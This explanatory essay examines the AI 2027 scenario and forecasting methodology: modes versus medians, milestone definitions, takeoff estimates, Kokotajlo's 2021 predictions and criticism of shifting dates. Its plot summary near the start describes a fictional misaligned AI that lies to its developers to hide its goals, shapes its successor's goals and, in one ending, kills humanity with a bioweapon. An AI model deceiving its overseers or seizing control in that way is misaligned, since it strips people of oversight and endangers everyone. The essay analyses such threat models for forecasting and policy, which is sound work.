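# Why the dates in AI scenarios shift, and what stays useful when they do

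## What a dated AI scenario claims

An AI scenario is a detailed, chronological story about one possible future of artificial intelligence, usually with a date for each event. Forecasters write these stories to fill in details that general warnings leave out, such as who builds the dangerous system and who decides what happens next. The best documented is *AI 2027*, which a small research group called the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-author Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, did much of the work on timing. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", and accepted that this meant depicting one future out of many. They have since moved their own forecast dates several times, in both directions, but the dates in the story have not changed. How much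 this undermines the scenario depends on what it claimed.

### The plot of AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and trains its AIs mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026 its AI assistants make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In January 2027 a model named Agent-2 triples the pace, and in February China steals that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. In March OpenBrain automates coding with Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that does the programming in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineer. By September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research as a whole. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers tried to give it. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives by December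 2027 in the main line of the story.

Before that, the scenario splits into two endings. OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has lied to them about research that might have exposed its goals, and someone leaks the evidence. With China only months behind, a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to continue or slow down. In the "race" ending, they continue. The US government spreads the AI through the military and the administration, the AI oversees a rapid build-up of robots, and in 2030 it releases a bioweapon that wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools the computing power of its leading projects, brings in outside researchers and returns to a design whose written reasoning people can monitor. The combined project builds a superintelligence that serves a small committee of company leaders and officials, and the United States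 makes a deal with China's AI, which is misaligned but weaker.

### Five claims in two steps

In the middle of that plot, a superhuman coder appears in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher follows about half a year later. Anyone who asserts this makes five claims: both systems will exist, the coder will come first, it will help to produce the researcher, the gap will be about six months, and the coder will arrive in March 2027. In the story, the coder helps because automated coding lets OpenBrain produce many training environments, which teach the coder itself, Agent-3, better judgement about research. Many thousands of Agent-3 copies then make the advances that lead to Agent-4, the superhuman researcher.

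These claims can be wrong independently. If the same two systems arrived in 2031, six months apart and for the same reason, only the date would be wrong. If the coder arrived on time but the researcher took another three years, the first date would be right but the predicted interval would be much too short. If human scientists made the decisive discovery and the automated coders only saved the company money, the order and even the dates might be right, but the causal explanation would be wrong.

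Some of the order in a scenario is true by definition, so nobody deserves credit for predicting it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast* that coding is part of AI research, so a fully superhuman AI researcher cannot arrive before a superhuman coder. They also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a fully superhuman researcher, or very close to one, in which case the two would arrive at about the same time. Claims about what people do and what goals the AI develops could more easily be wrong. For example, in the scenario China steals a model before the government has secured the company, and the AI acquires its own long-term goals before anyone can reliably detect them.

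The *shape* of a scenario is the order of its events, the causes that link them and the points where it could branch. *Pace* is how fast events follow one another compared with the speed the scenario depicts. The *date* of an event is its place on the calendar. Forecasters can express pace as a multiplier, which is actual speed divided by predicted speed. Suppose the multiplier is 0.65 from publication onwards. The superhuman coder, which the scenario places 23 months after publication, then takes 23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months and slips from March 2027 to March 2028. Superintelligence, placed 32 months after publication, takes 49 months and slips from December 2027 to May 2029. The shape stays the same, but superintelligence is delayed by 17 months and the superhuman coder by 12.

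AI 2027 also includes details that its authors never expected to get right. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the main points (timing, misalignment, government involvement) and then had to fill in particulars that were individually improbable. He gave the specific goals they assigned to the AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Always choosing the most likely next event would not have solved the problem, because the story would have been too uneventful. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years.

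### Mode, median and percentile

A story needs one date for each event. A forecaster who is honest about uncertainty spreads probability over many dates, and can reduce that spread to a single year in more than one way. An invented forecast for an AI milestone shows how these methods differ.

| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives then | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
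| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 17% | 42% |
| 2029 | 12% | 54% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 46%, with no single year above 8% | 100% |

The terms follow the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The *modal year* is the single most likely year, here 2027, though it is still 80% likely to be wrong. The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived. Here it falls in 2029, around the end of August if that year's 12% is spread evenly. A *percentile* generalises the median to other probabilities. The end of 2027 is the 25th percentile of this forecast, and the 90th cannot fall before the middle of 2034, because no year after 2029 holds more than 8%.

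So the same forecaster can truthfully answer "2027" or "2029" on the same day. Someone who hears the first answer in spring and the second in autumn will report a two-year delay, even though the forecaster's opinion hasn't changed. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had made this mistake by comparing its old mode with a new median.

The real forecast looked much like the invented one. A footnote to the AI Futures Project's scenario said the story depicted "something like our mode" and put the authors' median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything) somewhat later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text for a general audience, gave dates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the burst of AI-driven progress had moved to 2028 by publication, though his mode was still 2027, and others on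 the team had medians running into the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning faster than about four outcomes in five. On the invented forecast, a story that reaches the milestone at the end of 2027 would be faster than three outcomes in four.

"The AI 2027 forecast" could mean any of several numbers, because *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives both model results and all-things-considered forecasts. The model results come from running a mathematical model thousands of times with different assumptions. An *all-things-considered forecast* is a forecaster's final judgement after allowing for doubts about the models. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028, but his all-things-considered median was 2030 because he suspected that the models rested on a confusion or left something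 out. His 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic got a median of 2027 from both models and settled on 2028.

### Why the late dates stretch so far

Real forecasts are lopsided, like the invented one. In December 2025, Lifland's final forecast for full coding automation in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The 90th percentile was more than fifty years after the median, while the 10th was only five years before it. Kokotajlo expected AGI sooner but still gave a 6% chance that it would not exist by 2050.

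An obvious reason is that a milestone nobody has reached cannot arrive before today, while nothing sets a latest date. The arithmetic of growth rates pushes the same way. Lifland and Jurkovic worked partly from the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The AI they started from completed 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland's central guess was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, which is about 16 doublings away if a year has 2,000 working hours. They thought a doubling would take 4.5 months, with a plausible range from 2.5 to 9. Sixteen doublings take six years at the central rate, a little over three at the fast end and twelve at the slow end. Being wrong by a factor of about two saves less than three years in one direction and costs six in the other. (Their full model produced earlier dates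 than this, since it also allowed for doublings that get quicker and for AI speeding up the research.)

Lifland told AXRP that AI companies cannot keep multiplying their spending, chips and research staff at the current rate, so if the milestone does not come within a few years, progress towards it should slow. A milestone that just misses that window can therefore arrive much later. The current approach may also lack something that requires a scientific discovery. Kokotajlo suggested two candidates, learning continuously on the job and learning from less data, but he was unsure that automating AI research needed either.

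The median can therefore move while the mode stays the same. If five percentage points in the invented forecast move from 2028 to the years after 2029, the running total at the end of 2029 falls to 49% and the median moves into 2030, but the most likely year is still 2027.

### The milestones and their definitions

People mean different things by "AGI", so there is no single answer to when it will arrive. The AI Futures Project instead forecasts a series of narrower milestones. The first in this table was the headline of its April 2025 forecast, which it later replaced with the second. The other definitions are current.

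| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, each doing the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as its best engineer |
| Automated Coder (AC) | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI |
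| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | The AI is ahead of the company's top researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks; the authors use this as their definition of AGI |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

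Dates for different milestones are forecasts of different events. An Automated Coder need only match a human coding staff that works without AI, while a superhuman coder must work 30 times faster than the best engineer and run in great numbers, so a forecast of an Automated Coder in 2029 neither contradicts nor revises a forecast of a superhuman coder in 2030. In April 2025, Lifland's medians were 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Quoting the first date one month and the second the next would suggest a one-year delay, although his forecast had not changed. A milestone's definition can also change while its name stays the same. In April 2025, a superhuman AI researcher had to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than its human counterparts, but the AI Futures Project dropped that requirement in December.

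Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. The same project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that asked about two milestones that sound nearly alike. The median answer was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Answers also depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability. The project cites that effect as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI.

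A forecast's date also depends on the conditions attached to it. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder internally, perhaps months before the public saw it. Their published curves assumed no catastrophe, no serious supply disruption and no deliberate slowdown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. A date of that sort is an estimate of when a milestone could come. If governments or companies hold back, the milestone will come later, by an amount the forecast doesn't cover.

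### Timelines and takeoff

Forecasters use *timelines* for predictions of when milestones will arrive, and most of the argument is about the first big one, coding automation or AGI. *Takeoff* is the period from automated coding or automated AI research to superintelligence. The two need separate forecasts because they rest on different evidence. Forecasters can extend benchmark trends to predict when coding will be automated, but they have no record of what happens afterward. They can only reason about whether AIs that improve AI research will start a feedback loop strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

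Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and asked what would follow if nobody increased the computing power used for training. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would need on their own, then how many times faster the research would go with AI doing it. They guessed that going from coder to researcher would take humans four years, leaving aside the 15% case where there is no gap. The speed-up starts at 5 and reaches 25 by the end of the gap, so the four years shrink to between two and ten months; the simulation gave a median of just under four months. The later gaps would take humans 19 and then 95 years, but the speed-up rises to 250 and finally 2,000, so more than a century of human research fits into about thirteen months.

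| Milestone | Date in the story | Median, given a coder in March 2027 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

In the last row, even if the coder arrives on schedule, the authors' 80% interval for superintelligence runs from three months after that to some time in the next century. Their interval for the human-only work in the final gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The year-long takeoff that readers remember is the middle of a very wide range, and the authors cautioned in a later note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

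The forecasts for when coding is automated and how fast takeoff follows are linked, but Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree about how. Lifland told AXRP that early coding automation would be a sign that capability requires relatively little computing and research, which should make the takeoff fast too. By the same reasoning, late automation suggests a slow takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo wrote that part of him expects the reverse, because a later start would leave far more computing power available when the threshold is crossed. The two forecasts can also shift in opposite directions. In January 2026, Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than his model's output, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the modelled takeoff was too slow. A pace multiplier measured before coding automation is therefore weak evidence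 about the pace afterwards, and a scenario that runs late in its first half could still run on time, or fast, in its second.

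## The view that the order of events matters more than the dates

While Kokotajlo and his co-authors were drafting *AI 2027*, his median estimate for the arrival of AGI moved from 2027 to 2028. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided against it. Kokotajlo later explained that rewriting would have taken a long time and that the extra year "didn't really change any of the implications". On this view, debate should focus on the order of events in a scenario, and the dates are working assumptions that the authors can revise as evidence comes in.

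The best argument for the view is that the reasons behind the plot don't depend on the year. In the story, China steals the American model because that model is close to automating coding and China is well behind. OpenBrain's leaders want to press on despite the warning signs because China is by then only months behind. Agent-4 can pass its own goals to its successor because it does the research that produces the successor. If the same events began in 2031, the committee would face the same choice with the same few months to spare, and a government that had prepared for that choice would be better off even though the predicted date was wrong by four years.

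Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027, and point out that the US military finds it worthwhile to game out a war over Taiwan. A war game needs a date to settle what ships and missiles each side has, but it can be useful even if the war comes five years later or never. The comparison is limited because officers who run a war game don't normally offer it as a forecast, while Kokotajlo and colleagues offered AI 2027 as one. They wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and put a year in the title.

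### Why the story has dates at all

Kokotajlo was arguing for dated stories well before AI 2027. He wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a history of each year from 2022 to 2026, for a workshop on such stories. He complained that most serious conversation about the future stays abstract. He liked AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's stories of AI disaster but wished they gave dates, durations or any numbers at all.

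He also argues that writing out the detail can change the writer's mind. In an interview for Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he said that a possibility sometimes looks sensible until someone tries to tell it as a story and finds it incoherent: "You can't fix the plot holes." Something that sounded crazy can also turn out to consist of steps that each make sense.

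The AI 2027 team ran into a gap of this kind. Lifland told AXRP that they spent a while trying to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months. They couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that would buy more time and still seem realistic, so the slowdown ending they published needs some luck. That finding would interest a policymaker in any year, but it reflects what a few well-informed writers could imagine, and someone with more diplomatic experience might have filled the gap.

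Kokotajlo gives a smaller example from 2021. When his story reached a time when huge numbers of people talk to chatbots, he realised that people would ask them about their feelings and politics, and that companies would have to shape the answers. He told Collier that he thought of this only because the story had got that far.

Dates also help a writer notice when claims don't fit together. Someone who puts a new model in March 2027 has to make the supply of chips, the size of the training run and China's lag fit that date. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote his scenario one year at a time, treating 2022 as having happened before he wrote 2023, and so on. He contrasted this with ordinary fiction, where the author knows the ending and arranges the events to reach it. AI 2027 was also written in chronological order, then scrapped after the first complete version and written again the same way. It drew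 on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

A detailed story is still unlikely to be true. If a plot requires ten events and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. Kokotajlo accepts this, and calls scenarios a complement to ordinary forecasting, in which people put probabilities on a few specific claims. Lifland told AXRP that the aim was to make the story "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had". He thinks it probably includes too few strange events, although each extra one would have given critics something else to call absurd.

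The same arithmetic is awkward for anyone who keeps the order but drops the dates, because a long, exact order of events is improbable too. Defenders of this view need a sequence less detailed than the full plot, and they need to say how detailed it should be.

The foreword to AI 2027 gives accountability as another reason for concreteness. By "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions", and asking those who disagree to do the same in public, the authors hoped to make it possible to judge years later who was right. Treating the dates as provisional weakens that accountability, because a prediction with no deadline can't fail, and the more freely the authors move the dates, the harder it is to show they were wrong. In practice they have let their predictions be tested. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable items at about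 65% of the predicted pace, a figure that could be calculated only because the scenario had dates.

### How 2027 became the year

The first version of the scenario dates from early 2024, over a year before publication. The story was set to match Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which was then 2027. Lifland told AXRP that, as he recalled, Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks, which require them to break down a problem, notice their own mistakes and change approach when they get stuck. He reasoned that companies had not yet done much training aimed at those skills, so a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. On every benchmark he could find, extending the trend also had AIs reaching the top score by around 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo adds that he had a very crude early version of one of the timelines models the team later published.

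Further modelling and new evidence pushed his median back a year, but he still thought 2027 the most likely single year, and the team left the story alone. Alexander admitted on Astral Codex Ten that the date "would be annoying to change". Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust the computing figures late in the process without changing much else, but moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as slow, meant reworking the narrative. The published timelines forecast mostly explained the team's reasoning and checked a date they already had.

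Kokotajlo said that they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. The date was therefore provisional, but they could tolerate a year's slip in one author's median without changing it.

The date was also one author's, Kokotajlo's. Lifland's own median for AGI was in the mid-2030s a year before publication and about 2031 when the scenario appeared. He has said that AI 2027 was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that giving one person the final say is better than design by committee. He thinks it is fine to set a story in the modal year as long as the authors say so and the year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of their forecast. Alexander's "80th percentile fast scenario" corresponds to the 20th percentile of arrival dates, which is inside that range but near its early end. Lifland later conceded that it would probably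 have been reasonable to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's. He hadn't really considered it, because 2027 seemed plausible enough and Kokotajlo was leading the project.

There may have been a persuasive motive as well. Lifland thinks he was partly influenced by how important it was to tell people that things could get crazy very soon, but he isn't sure this was decisive. He denies that the team explicitly chose the year to help the story spread. Kokotajlo had wanted the title "What 2027 Looks Like", to match his 2021 essay, but colleagues persuaded him that it should be short and include the number. In hindsight, he thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

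This supports the claim that the authors were not firmly committed to the date. It also means the year on the cover was partly left over from early 2024, so it is a weaker basis for a headline than the phrase "modal year" suggests.

Readers pointed out a further problem that affects any story written one step at a time. Suppose a plot has ten steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking two months and a 40% chance of taking five. A writer who gives every step its most likely duration, two months, finishes the story in 20 months. The average total is 32 months, and the chance that every step takes only two months is 0.6%. AI 2027 limited this bias by taking its overall date from a forecast of the whole process.

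The 2021 essay may show the bias. Kokotajlo's median at the time was around 2029, but when he continued the story from 2026 in an unpublished draft, working out each year from the one before, an AI takeover happened in 2027.

### What happened to the 2021 predictions

*What 2026 Looks Like* is the main reason people take its author's later dates seriously. He published it in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, and wrote that he fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly, but events stayed closer to it than he had predicted.

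The most systematic check is Spicer's (2025) *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*, which takes 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from the essay and scores each for correctness and difficulty. The printed totals don't add up, but the yearly counts give 19 fully right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were fully right, compared with seven of the sixteen for 2024. Spicer found the claims about technology more accurate than those about society, and thought the essay had, if anything, underestimated what AIs would be able to do.

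Spicer scored the predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who by then was working with Kokotajlo. Some of the predictions were also vague, such as the claim that in 2022 "the hype is building". Graders can also disagree about whether a prediction came true. Spicer counted the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive correct ones. When Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo a year later, Collier objected that companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

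Scoring claims one at a time can't show whether they came true in the right order or for the right reason. Comparing seven of the larger claims with what happened gives a better idea of both.

| Prediction | Year in the essay | What happened | What was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and earn it back within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023 | Event and year |
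| The United States restricts chip exports to China | 2024 | It did so in late 2022 | Event |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | Most new factories were late and the shortage got worse | Neither |
| Developers stop focusing on bigger models and have them run for longer, in teams, before answering | 2025 | Long written reasoning and groups of cooperating agents were in wide use by then | Event and year |
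| An AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | An AI called Cicero came close in 2022 | Event, roughly |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | They did, in the judgement of both Collier and Kokotajlo | Event and year, but not the cause |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political territories | 2024 to 2026 | Mostly did not happen | Neither |

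The technical predictions held up best. Kokotajlo described them to Collier as a progression from AIs that predict text to AIs that generate it, then to AIs that write out their reasoning, then to agents. He worked out each step by asking what the obvious next use of the technology would be. The steps came in the order he predicted and at about the time he predicted, though he thinks he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

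His explanation of the last step was wrong. In the essay, developers train language models on large numbers of games, starting with Diplomacy, and the skills carry over to practical assistants. Companies actually trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research. AI success at Diplomacy had come three years early and played no such part. Even that success was doubtful because, as Kokotajlo recalls, Cicero held its own only against people who didn't know they were playing an AI. The essay therefore predicted the right event in the right year but was wrong about how it would come about. A reader who had prepared for the route it described, for example by studying how game-playing AIs behave, would have focused on the wrong systems.

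Of his larger misses, Kokotajlo finds propaganda the hardest to explain. He had imagined each political camp with its own AI-moderated corner of the internet. He suggested to Collier that he had extended a trend from 2021, when technology companies openly steered debate through moderation, and that this later became unfashionable. But he also thinks covert influence could be larger than anyone outside the companies can measure. On the chip shortage, he overestimated how fast new factories would open. His forecast for chatbot use was too slow. He had hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots in 2026, and says the true figure is already in the billions.

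Supporters of the order-first view often cite this record, but it supports them less directly than it seems to. Evidence that order is more reliable than dates would be a forecast whose dates were badly off but whose order held, and most of the essay's successes got both right. The two events with the worst dates, chip controls and Diplomacy, were also out of order, since both happened before the revenue boom of 2023 that they follow in the essay. This is to be expected, because the order survives if every event slips by two years, but not if one event moves that far and the rest stay put.

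Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 essay should raise her confidence in him, and he answered "not zero, but not infinite either". He said AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technological change: very large groups of agents working together, AIs that keep learning as they work, new designs, and then an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly speed up their own improvement. He has also written that the 2021 essay described fairly ordinary growth in capabilities, while AI 2027 describes such growth for about two years before "things go wild".

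The 2021 essay was also less of an outlier than it looks now. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him at the time that it seemed about right. He thinks his advantage came from paying attention to the right things before many others did and extrapolating in fairly simple ways. Far more people were watching the same trends by 2025, so the same method should give less of an edge. People still discuss the essay because it did well, so a fair test would also include the forgotten stories others wrote around the same time.

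### What the sequence has to add

Anyone who believed only that AI would improve could have predicted in 2021 that models would get better, more people would use them and companies would spend more money. Those correct predictions are weak evidence for any particular sequence of events. Spicer allowed for this with the difficulty score, which ran from 1 for things already generally known to 5 for a claim with no trend behind it. The prediction that developers would turn from making models bigger to making them run longer is stronger evidence than the prediction that chatbots would be popular, because a sensible person could have expected the opposite.

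AI 2027 contains claims that pass this test. In its scenario, AI companies automate their own research before AI transforms the rest of the economy, and the robot factories come a year after the intelligence explosion. China closes most of the gap by theft. Warning signs of misalignment appear while there is still time to act, but they are ambiguous enough that a committee could disagree about them. Someone who expected AI to improve could still reject all of these claims. They might expect ordinary businesses and factories to adopt AI over decades, with research automated last, or expect developers to catch dangerous goals early and fix them easily.

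For the order-first view to succeed, its holders have to say beforehand which outcomes of this sort would count against it, and it would help to have other stories to compare. The authors planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Lifland told AXRP that some people sent them in, but that they were less exciting than the team had hoped. In 2021 Kokotajlo had challenged anyone who held the essay's errors against him to produce a story from the same year that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair reply to a critic who claims to forecast better, but not to one who thinks that nobody can forecast at that level of detail and that "I don't know" would have been more accurate than either story.

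Kokotajlo has made one claim that makes the sequence itself testable. Some readers who thought AGI was more than 20 years away told him that *What 2026 Looks Like* seemed about right. He thought they had missed what it implied, and asked them to name any ability an AI would need to speed up AI research or to take over that the AIs in his 2026 didn't already have in some weak but quickly growing form. If he is right, anyone who sees the early steps happen should expect the later ones soon after. If the early steps happen and the later ones don't follow for decades, then the order was uninformative where it mattered most, and changing the dates wouldn't fix that.

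## The view that moving the dates discredits the scenario

In November 2025, seven months after AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo wrote online that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the story. He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. He was now telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The post caused a row, although it contained little news, because he had already given a median of about the end of 2029 in August, according to the AI Futures Project's record of its authors' forecasts.

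Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models lead to AGI, treated the post as a retraction in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He was less concerned about the date than about Washington making policy, and investors rebuilding the economy, around what he saw as a fantasy. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled. When the scenario first appeared, Marcus had called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading people that AGI is close.

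Marcus also said Kokotajlo had come around to the view that AGI probably won't arrive this decade. That overstates their agreement, because Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 implies a nearly even chance that it will. Marcus went much further, saying that AGI would not arrive in Donald Trump's second term. That is also a dated forecast, and it can be checked when the term ends in January 2029.

Other critics wanted the title to change with the forecast. One reader suggested "If AI was 2027". He argued that most people never see the small corrections, so when they finally notice a change, the authors seem to have altered the prediction to fit the evidence. One of the authors replied that the team shared this worry, but that renaming was a lot of trouble just to repeat something they had said from the start. They preferred to publish more scenarios with other dates. On 22 November 2025 Kokotajlo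 and colleagues kept the title but added a paragraph to the scenario's front page, saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median.

Some of the criticism came from people who share the authors' fears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, said that putting a year in the title had gained attention in the short term but would hurt credibility once 2027 came. Someone replied that if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the team, and if it isn't, the title "AI 2029" would not have helped them. That is probably right about the title, but it implies that the authors' reputation depends on roughly when things happen as well as on the order.

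### Whether a forecast with a movable date can be wrong

If a forecaster can always postpone the event, no observation counts against the forecast. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) gives an example. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he gave the end of 2027 as the date for AI that does anything digital at a superhuman level. The predicted date was 20 months away the first time and 16 months away the second. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no answer.

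In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it roughly 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like the ones that had already failed. A date that stays 20 years away for half a century gives almost no information about when the event will happen.

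But Armstrong and Sotala compared predictions by many different people, so their result is a reason to distrust AI forecasts in general and can't show that any one forecaster keeps postponing. Between 2018 and the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's own expected wait for AGI shrank from about 50 years to under five. The AI Futures Project puts his median at about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2029 in August 2021 and 2027 by the end of 2022 (the first two are rough inferences from probabilities he gave for 2040). His median then stayed at 2027 for two years, whereas someone who always needed the event to be a comfortable distance away would have moved it later. But between January 2025 and January 2026 it moved later by almost three and a half years, so the expected wait grew. A critic who had seen only that year would reasonably have suspected him of habitual postponement.

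One way to guard against endless postponement is to agree on a checkpoint beforehand. Valentine's essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) proposes that if the world in 2028 feels basically as it did in 2025, people who have been focusing on AI doom should stop and reconsider. Valentine suspects that some of the dread has emotional sources and would shift to a new date when the old one passed.

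How much an uneventful 2027 should change anyone's mind depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose one forecaster gave a 25% chance that a milestone would arrive by the end of 2027, a sceptic gave 2%, and an onlooker trusted them equally. If the milestone doesn't arrive, the onlooker should favour the sceptic by 57% to 43%, because the sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 98% and the forecaster gave it 75%. If the forecaster had said 80% instead of 25%, the onlooker should favour the sceptic by 83% to 17%. One respondent to Valentine had a median in the early 2030s and said that in an uneventful 2028 he would still think there were probably only a few years left. His answer is consistent with his forecast, even though it sounds evasive.

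The defence against the charge of unfalsifiability is therefore that people can score published probabilities even when they can't refute them outright. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance. That estimate scores 0.0036 if the prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true. A vague statement that AGI may come soon can't be scored this way.

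The same author thinks Anthropic deserves some credit for naming a date, but wishes it had defined its terms more precisely and made predictions about the months before. AI 2027 made such predictions, and by July 2026 new data had led the AI Futures Project to raise its estimate of the pace from 65% to a preliminary 75%. The team graded its own predictions, and the result depends on how the grades are averaged. In the original grading, averaging by category of prediction gave 58% to 66% and averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the team led with the lower result.

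Warnings without dates are more exposed to the charge of being unfalsifiable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) directs that charge at Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, not at AI 2027. Anyone who answers Marcus by dropping the dates moves closer to the position the paper attacks.

But dated probabilities are hard to test when a forecast has a long tail, because a year in which nothing happens barely counts against it. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for coding automation had such a tail, so no single uneventful year could count much against it, and a decisive result would take decades. Critics can get an answer sooner by scoring the intermediate predictions and asking the forecasters for probabilities on events a few months away.

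### Detail makes a story convincing and less likely

Marcus accepted in 2025 that the future could conceivably go as AI 2027 described, but thought it vastly more likely that it would not. The same is true of any detailed story, but readers don't feel it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

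Another experiment in the same paper is closer to scenario writing. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. The analysts rated the second event over three times as likely, even though it required more to happen. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

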